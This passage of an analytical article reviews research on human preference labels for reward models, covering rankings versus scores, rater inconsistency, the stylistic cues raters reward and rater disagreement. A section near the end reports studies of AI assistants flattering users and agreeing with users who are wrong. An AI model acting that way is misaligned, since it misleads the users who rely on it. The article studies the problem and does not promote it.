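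A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a format that allows $N$ answers can record at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Four responses have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them can record at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits. Four scores on a seven-point scale have $7^4$ = 2,401 possible combinations, so they can record at most about 11.2 bits.

A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise labels, one for each pair. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) describes how OpenAI turned raters' rankings into pairs this way for InstructGPT. Six separate choices could hold six bits, but six labels from one ranking hold at most 4.6, because some follow from the others. If A beats B and B beats C, A has to beat C. One mistake can also affect several labels. A rater who misreads the best response and ranks it last gets three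 of the six wrong.

Raters who judge each pair separately can contradict themselves, such as by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found contradictions in 15% of the small groups of responses given to one AI judge, most of them involving ties. A ranking makes such contradictions impossible, which removes some careless answers but also hides cases where the rater applied a different standard to each pair.

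Developers often discard the extra information in scores. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a simple method that pairs the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, so that four scores are reduced to one choice.

### What one click leaves out about importance

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show why it matters how much better one response is than another, even to a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more valuable.

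No training method that uses only choices can always find the model the developer would prefer, because the same set of choices is compatible with different preferences between models. This is a proven worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often developers end up with the wrong model.

Counting how many people pick each response doesn't show how much better one response is than the other. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct health information to dangerous misinformation. The votes would look the same in both cases, even though the second difference matters much more.

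Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The amount was high for a pair in which one response was a complete answer about data structures and the other was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". It was low for a pair in which both responses explained the nuclear family accurately but one was more formal. The raters reported that naming an amount took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

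The amounts were hypothetical, and the researchers put raters on a common scale by dividing each rater's amounts by how much those amounts varied. This stops a rater who names large sums from dominating the data, but it also erases any real difference in how much raters care. The amounts do seem to contain more than noise, because a model trained on them predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The first model had the advantage of training on the same kind of answer it was predicting, but that wouldn't have helped if the amounts were random.

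### More room, but not always more signal

Raters record less than the limits in the table because they don't use every possible answer equally often, and they don't mean every answer they give. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored responses from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the scores were above 4. A rater who uses only 5, 6 and 7 can record at most 1.6 bits per score, compared with 2.8 for a rater who uses all seven scores equally often.

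Raters also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response "much better" favoured the same side on a repeat 73.9% of the time. For "slightly better", the figure was 58.6%. Suppose each rater has a stable preference and picks the wrong side with probability $e$. Two answers then match with probability $m$, and each choice of side carries $I$ bits about the stable preference:

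$$m = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \qquad I = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

A match rate of 73.9% implies that raters pick the wrong side about 15% of the time and that each choice carries 0.38 bits of information. A match rate of 58.6% implies an error rate of about 29% and 0.13 bits per choice. These figures are rough, because the formula counts every mismatch as a slip and the study repeated only 75 comparisons. With so few, the gap between the two grades could be chance. If the gap is real, the grade is worth storing, because developers can use it to decide which choices to trust.

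### The 2023 conflict between scores and choices

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the two most common formats lead to the same labels. They generated responses with Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. People scored each response on its own and also compared responses in pairs, with the option of calling the two equal. The researchers converted the scores into choices, so that a response with a 5 beat one with a 4. The table shows the results for 500 pairs.

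| | Chose "equal" | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scored response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scored response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Scores and choices conflicted for 59.4% of the pairs, mostly because one format produced a tie and the other didn't. People scored one response higher but chose the other for only 14.2% of pairs. However, both formats produced a winner for only 41.5% of pairs, so the winners differed in about a third of those.

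The conflict between scores and choices may have little to do with the format, since changing the format produced about as much conflict as changing the person. When Bansal and colleagues measured how often people agreed with each other on choices, they gave half credit if only one of the two labels was a tie. By that rule, one person's choice matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. Applying the same rule to the table gives a 63% match between scores and choices.

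The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when scoring responses than when choosing between them, but their evidence is inconsistent. They report in their abstract that people scored denser responses higher and preferred accuracy when choosing. In the example they discuss at length, people chose the denser response but scored it lower.

They also tested whether the format changes which model looks better. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. People compared these picks and a random Alpaca response with answers from an older OpenAI model.

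| How people judged | Gain in win rate from the reward model trained on scores | Gain from the reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By scoring | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

A developer who asked people to choose would have picked the reward model trained on choices, while one who asked for scores would have seen almost no difference. This matters more than the 59.4% because a company may use such a test to decide what to release. With 553 instructions, though, the gap of about six points in the first row could be partly due to chance.

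### The same raters in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a study much like the first part of this one. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, each with two responses, and recruited 33 computer science students. Each student scored responses from 1 to 5 and compared the same responses in pairs, at a different time and in a different order. Two students judged each item.

The students' scores and choices matched for 60% of pairs, compared with 40.6% in 2023. If a tie counts as compatible with any answer, they matched for 88% of pairs. In the other 12%, the scores and choices favoured opposite responses. This reversal rate was similar to the one in 2023, but the overall rate of conflict was a third lower, probably because the students called fewer pairs equal.

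The study never had students use the same format twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining conflict came from the format. Some would have occurred anyway, because people don't always repeat a choice even in the same format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that people agree more when they compare responses than when they score them. The agreement between two students' preferences, measured by kappa, was 0.40 when they compared responses and 0.38 when the researchers worked out the preferences from their scores.

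Only about a quarter of the items that strongly divided the students in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends mainly on the format and the choice of rater, and that very few items are ambiguous for everyone. The claim about format and raters is plausible, but two raters per item are too few to establish that very few items are ambiguous for everyone. If half of all people would pick A for the headache question and half would pick B, two raters would still agree half the time, so the item could look clear in one format and disputed in the other by chance.

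Language models also labelled the items. In one test, the response that was more predictable to a model counted as its preference. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, with a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with people. Hardly any of the items that divided the models also divided the students. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small for an AI judge, so these results may not apply to the judges developers use now.

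### Near-equal videos and Chinese paintings

Studies of media other than text have found large differences between formats, but in opposite directions. In *SoliReward*, a project on reward models for AI-generated video, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing people to choose between two videos of similar quality makes the data noisy. They instead had people judge whether a single video passed or failed on a specific question, such as whether bodies were deformed or objects moved in a physically plausible way.

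Five people labelled a sample of videos in both formats. They agreed 77.3% of the time on pass or fail (Fleiss' kappa 0.49) and 54.7% of the time on comparisons (kappa 0.35). The raw percentages exaggerate the gap, because people were less likely to agree by chance on comparisons. The comparison figures imply chance agreement of about 30%, which is impossible with only two answers, so the task probably had a tie option or several grades. Kappa corrects for chance and is still higher for pass or fail. But Lian and colleagues didn't report agreement separately for near-equal pairs, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

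A pass-or-fail label also loses information that a comparison would keep. Lian and colleagues treat two passing videos as equal, but not two failing ones, because one may be much worse than the other. They acknowledge that even two passes are equal only for some questions. Both headache answers might pass a test for "mentions a doctor", although B urges a visit today and A suggests one only if the pain continues.

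Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* that comparisons worked better than scores. They asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings of three types, with five experts for each type. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities and compared 612 pairs on each quality. The researchers turned the scores and the comparisons into rankings and measured how similar the experts' rankings were using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

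| Study | Separate judgements | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, chatbot responses | 0.38 | 0.40 | Weighted kappa |
| Lian and colleagues, videos | 0.49 | 0.35 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Zhao and colleagues, paintings | 0.70 | 0.80 | Kendall's W |

(The measures differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.)

An expert who compares 612 pairs supplies far more judgements than one who gives 50 scores. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage over scores when the number of judgements was equal. The advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. But comparisons alone couldn't show whether a painting deserved a 2 or a 4, so the researchers set the scale using the scores on which experts agreed most.

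The three results are easier to reconcile if the question matters as much as the format. An annotator can judge whether a hand has six fingers without making a comparison, but there is no obvious standard for passing or failing an image on "artistic conception". For the headache answers, a developer could ask separately whether each one mentions the warning signs, and then ask which is more reassuring.

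### Ties and close pairs

Another problem with comparisons is that AI judges rarely declare ties. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four models pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The models gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. In a second test, the researchers rewrote the losing response in a pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, which reversed about 35% of verdicts from comparisons and 9% of those from scores.

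Scores may look more stable partly because they are coarse. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using a five-point scale gave the response GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time. When a judge gives both responses a 4, the scores don't reward a flattering tone, but they may also fail to penalise a missing warning sign.

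How much these conflicts matter depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that account for most of an AI judge's inconsistency often matter least for ranking models, because the two responses are so close. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that people saw less difference between the responses in conflicting pairs. A developer who is ranking two chatbots over thousands of prompts can therefore tolerate many such conflicts. A developer training a reward model on forced choices cannot discount them in the same way, because a nearly random choice between two good answers gets the same kind of label as a choice between safe and dangerous advice.

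## What a recorded choice measures

Some labels don't reflect a preference. Suppose a sixth rater joins the headache example and doesn't care which answer the user gets. The screen requires a choice, so the rater clicks A. The vote is now four to two for A, although no more people prefer A than before.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out how many labels are like this before deciding how to combine them. If the sixth rater has no preference, there is no point in deciding how much weight to give their label or in personalising a chatbot to them.

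### Answering without an opinion

Survey researchers have long studied this problem. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, people's first answers predicted their later ones so poorly that many people seemed to be answering at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, later argued that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results can change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an answer. Raters have another reason to answer, because they usually have to submit a choice to get paid.

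The psychologist Paul Slovic studied people who care about a question but work out their preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. People also choose differently depending on whether the same fact is worded as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

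A preference that someone constructs on the spot still contains information. A rater who imagines a different user each time may have good reasons to switch between the headache answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if the rater would pick A 75% of the time, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. They also grant that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract political question, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

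### Telling the types apart

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type | Example with the headache answers | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no view and clicks A to finish the task | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Picks A or B depending on which user comes to mind | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
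| Measurement artifact | Clicks A without having read B | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Picks B every time because safety matters most to them | Train on it |

They propose telling them apart by checking whether a rater's answers stay the same when they should. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the responses, or ask related questions to see whether the rater takes a coherent position. They estimate that the simplest check, repeating 5% of the items, would add $250 to a $5,000 project. At the other extreme, having raters redo 20–30% of the items after a week or two, testing different wordings, and interviewing some of the raters would raise costs by at least half.

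Repeating a question shows that an answer is unstable, but it doesn't show why. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same side in 68% of repeated comparisons. At least two explanations fit this figure exactly:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68 \qquad\qquad 0.36 \times 1 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

On the left, raters have a weak preference in every comparison and follow it 80% of the time. On the right, they have a fixed preference in 36% of comparisons and guess in the rest. A developer should keep all the labels in the first case and would like to discard most of them in the second. Asking raters a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both.

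Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also look at what the rater was judging. They treat a rater's wildly different scores for a routine greeting as a sign of a non-attitude, because they can't think of a preference that would produce them. When the varying scores are for a cautious reply to a controversial question, they assume the rater constructed a preference each time.

Consistency also doesn't prove that a label measures the right thing. A rater who always picks the longer response will give the same answer every time a question is repeated.

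### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses from 1 to 100. Among 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, they found 136 (20%) with scores at least 15 points apart. An appendix gives 55% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs) for what it describes as the same similarity threshold, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The larger count may include different models' responses to the same prompt, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

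A stricter test uses only the 44 of the 136 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello", a polite offer of help, as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether people can bury a geocache. A third gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

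The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases of inconsistent scoring as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common each type is in PRISM, because a rater with a stable preference would not have entered the sample.

The researchers classed all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they also present this as evidence for their categories. This is close to circular, since they had used content type to decide what counted as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that they were interpreting the scores and couldn't observe what raters were thinking.

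The greeting's different scores may also reflect the responses it was compared with. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes PRISM's scale as running from least to most preferred, with scores for several responses to a prompt. A rater might therefore give a greeting 100 when it is the best response available and 10 when it is the worst. The strict test didn't require the competing responses to be the same, so it can't rule this out.

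### Two requests about a nuclear reactor

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and the researchers selected a varied set of 150 with an emphasis on borderline cases. Because everyone scored every prompt, the data is unusually good for studying how individuals judge.

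Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set. They report that raters were inconsistent, again meaning a difference of at least 15 points, in 240 of 673 cases (36%). But the researchers considered only three of the pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of children abusing a cat. By the definitions in their appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers thought raters should.

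The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 17% of cases, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for help dangerously overriding a reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Even here, the difference may not be random. On average, raters scored the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so many of them reacted to the wording in the same way. The first request mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, and some raters may have taken the second for an engineering question. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others might disagree.

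### What happens when the inconsistent raters leave

The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing inconsistent raters from *PluriHarms* changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average scores by 13.2 points. Both figures depend on how they measured inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated:

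$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They split the raters at the median, so "filtering" removes about half of them.

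The more consistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. If the halves are about equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% is harder to trace. In an analysis in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these come to 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure, but a developer wouldn't apply both filters.

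A change in 11.3% of safety verdicts would still matter. However, the dataset deliberately contains many borderline prompts, where a small shift in the average can easily change the verdict. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change if they kept a random half of the raters, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from consistency.

A more serious problem is that the ratio may penalise careful judgement. The prompts within a theme aren't equally harmful, so a rater should give them different scores. Suppose two raters score the same five prompts about drugs, from the mildest to the most dangerous, and each rater's scores on their random set have a variance of 800.

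| | Scores | Average | Variance within the theme | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90, 92, 95, 95, 98 | 94 | 7.6 | About 0.01 |
| Discriminating rater | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 800 | 1.00 |

The filter would keep the strict rater, who barely distinguishes a mild question from a dangerous one, and drop the rater who does tell them apart. It would also raise the average harm score. The researchers found a strong correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score, which they interpret as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive. It could equally mean that people who judge each request on its details find fewer requests harmful than people who react to the topic.

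The filter might therefore remove people with a particular outlook. It probably doesn't remove a particular demographic group, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted inconsistency. But these traits are a poor guide to outlook on harm. Li and colleagues found that raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm scores, yet all the traits they tested explained only about 2% of the variation. A filter could remove most of the lenient raters and leave the demographic mix almost unchanged.

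Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model. Earlier evidence isn't encouraging, since Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by dropping the raters who disagreed with them most. A safer use of the consistency checks would be to fix confusing questions and collect more labels where answers are unstable.

### A cue or a taste

Even a perfectly stable choice can reflect a feature that is easy to notice rather than the quality the annotator is looking for. The best-known example is a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters perceived fewer factual errors in responses that sounded more assertive. These raters may have cared a great deal about accuracy, but they systematically mistook assertiveness for it.

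Other features matter to raters for their own sake. Rater 1 wanted something easy to read and would probably still prefer the short headache answer after talking to a doctor. Rater 5 picked the long answer for its warning signs. If a doctor pointed out that half the signs were wrong, rater 5 might switch, which would show that rater 5 had treated the long list as evidence of medical accuracy. A developer could test for this by giving raters the facts and asking them to choose again.

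Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find the features that labels reward without guessing them in advance. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

They first convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network that breaks complicated data into a few simpler parts, then learns 32 recurring differences for each dataset. An average pair shows about four of them. A language model reads examples of each difference and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis", and another model checks whether the description fits new pairs. Finally, the researchers estimate how each feature affects the chance of winning:

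$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly the feature and length, respectively, are linked to the raters' choices, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Including length prevents a feature from appearing to be preferred merely because it is common in longer responses.

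The table gives some of the results. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's 2022 project. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose the best of four responses, while the Reddit data uses votes on replies that people wrote.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
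| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
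| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Predicting raters' choices from these features achieves about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a conventional reward model does. Some Community Alignment raters also wrote down their reasons. A language model judged that these reasons matched at least one of the features found in the pair in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from those absent from the pair. The results are correlations, and the method uses only the two responses, not the prompt.

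Raters seem to have rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because the topic was irrelevant, not because they disliked environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, and 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to give lower scores to answers about sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

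The preference for lists over paragraphs looks more like a matter of taste. Community Alignment raters favoured lists overall, but they differed more on this than on any other feature, and the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Predictions for an individual improved slightly when the researchers estimated that person's preference from up to 16 earlier conversations. This suggests a stable difference between people, although some may be more inclined to take a list as a sign of careful work.

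The dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena is probably a real preference too, but most developers don't want to satisfy it. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and users voted for the response that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. In Coyne's terms, reversing the labels is a correction if the voters were extending the developer's judgement, and a falsification if the votes were meant to show what users like.

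The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF is harder to classify as a cue or a taste. In its expanded instructions, Anthropic asked for more humility on important questions, yet across the dataset raters tended to reject responses that hedged or deflected. They may have wanted a useful answer, or they may have taken confidence as a sign of knowledge, as in the study by Hosking and colleagues. The method can't distinguish these explanations, because it isn't designed to detect whether a response is correct. Raters also don't always prefer confident responses. PRISM raters, who often discussed contentious subjects, were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a response that asserted a definite opinion.

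The responses a rater sees also limit what a choice can measure. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses differ more in content, and came from one model that the developers had prompted for "diverse values". If neither headache answer had mentioned a doctor, no number of votes could have shown whether raters wanted an answer that did.

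### How much labels reward flattery

Agreement with the user is another possible cue. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery, so we would need to know whether the user was right before concluding, as many people did, that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter.

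*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score how far each response agreed with the user. The model matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

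| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

(The figures are in percentage points.)

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In each dataset, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which makes it less likely that raters are simply rewarding flattery.

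This is a fair summary of HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but less so of Chatbot Arena. Among the claim types the researchers report for Chatbot Arena, the gap is largest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which a good response should challenge. The size of this gap may be imprecise, because they included any type with more than 100 comparisons.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a separate analysis, also found that the datasets differ. It uses Cohen's kappa to measure how closely raters' choices follow a given trait. Kappa is positive when raters favour the trait and negative when they avoid it. For the trait of agreeing with a user who is factually wrong, kappa was 0.29 in Chatbot Arena data, −0.08 in PRISM and −0.36 in MultiPref, another preference dataset.

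Whether the rater is a real user may explain part of this. Chatbot Arena visitors judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only playing the part of a user. But Community Alignment's raters also judged replies to their own prompts and showed almost no preference for agreement, so being the user can't be the whole explanation. The three projects also differed in their topics, their instructions and the people they recruited.

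If most users in a dataset are right, raters who reward agreement for good reasons may still teach a reward model to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a reward model on the human labels to test it.

One study tested the effect of replacing the rater with an AI judge. The researchers selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, and had a language model write a grading rubric for each without mentioning flattery. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on the judge's scores. The model agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases when the rubric emphasised the value, and in 36.9% when the rubric favoured the opposite.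 The difference is modest, especially since the values were chosen to produce one, but it appeared for all 20.

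## Why raters disagree and what happens to their disagreement

Two raters can each have a firm, stable preference and still pick different answers to the headache question. Developers have mostly treated such disagreement as a fault in the data, and several routine steps remove it before reward model training. Removing it improves the labels if it is noise, in Kraus and Kroll's sense, but if it is signal, the developer may repeatedly lose the same people's opinions.

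### Agreement and chance

The agreement rate is how often two raters give the same label. For larger groups, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures disagreement as the share of all pairs of raters whose labels differ. The five raters in the headache example form ten pairs. Three pairs agree on A and one on B, so the agreement rate is 40%, the lowest possible for five people choosing between two answers.

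Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance in the same way as Fleiss' kappa, but for two raters. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time. If guessing would have produced 50%, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

These raters were a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that comes from a shared habit. If two raters each mark 90% of responses as safe without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). That is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so their kappa is zero. Now suppose that two raters compare pairs of responses and each picks the longer one 90% of the time, again without reading either. They also agree 82% of the time, but because the longer response is equally likely to be A or B, chance agreement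 on the labels is only 50%, and kappa is a respectable 0.64.

Developers can use guidelines to create such a habit deliberately. If a developer told raters to pick the shorter response, all five would pick A for the headache question, but the developer could have got the same label by counting words. Likewise, the raters to whom Röttger and colleagues gave detailed guidelines agreed more than the other groups, but this doesn't mean that their opinions about hate speech were more similar.

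A developer can also raise agreement by leaving out items that raters disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately asked students to judge "quality" without defining it. When the students compared responses, kappa for the direction and strength of their preferences was 0.43. Removing the roughly 13% of items on which two students were furthest apart raised it to 0.72. Removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement, even though no student changed their mind, but Dsouza and Kovatchev take the increase as a sign that the remaining data is of high quality.

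An agreement rate also does not show how disagreement is spread across comparisons. A rate of 73% could come from a dataset in which every comparison splits people 84% to 16%, or from one in which people are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. A developer needs several people to make the same comparison to tell these apart.

### What divides raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. The datasets' creators had published only the combined labels but gave the researchers the individual ones.

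| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Pick the better response or call a tie | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Raters preferred opposite responses | 39% | 24% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 11% | 15% |

(Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one.)

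The researchers left out pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none. The headache pair would count as divided, because raters 4 and 5 strongly prefer B. It wouldn't count as strongly divided, because nobody strongly prefers A.

They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
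|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | How technical the response is | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
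| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

(The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.)

Raters can disagree because the task is unclear. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database, one response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Raters also disagreed over style when one response took 356 words to answer whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and the other took 53. Refusals were another source of disagreement. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response said there were none and the other listed some. Raters also disagreed when responses contained errors. One response to a number theory question recommended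 the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, when the user wanted something else, and a rater who doesn't know number theory could easily miss the mistake.

The headache pair probably belongs in at least two categories. Raters 1 and 5 disagree about length, and it is unclear from the prompt whether the user wants relief or wants to know if the pain is serious.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. They report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the raters. Responses also differ in length when everyone agrees on the winner, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each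 dataset by cause of disagreement, their kappa was just under 0.6, which means they chose different causes fairly often.

The number of divided pairs is weak evidence that raters' tastes differ, because mistakes alone could produce about as many. If every pair had a right answer and each of four raters independently had a 12% chance of picking the wrong one, 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter, about the same as in MultiPref. Strongly divided pairs are somewhat better evidence, since a rater who slipped or didn't care seems less likely to mark a strong preference. But a rater who overlooked a serious error could be just as emphatic as one who spotted it.

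### Reward models and AI judges on divided pairs

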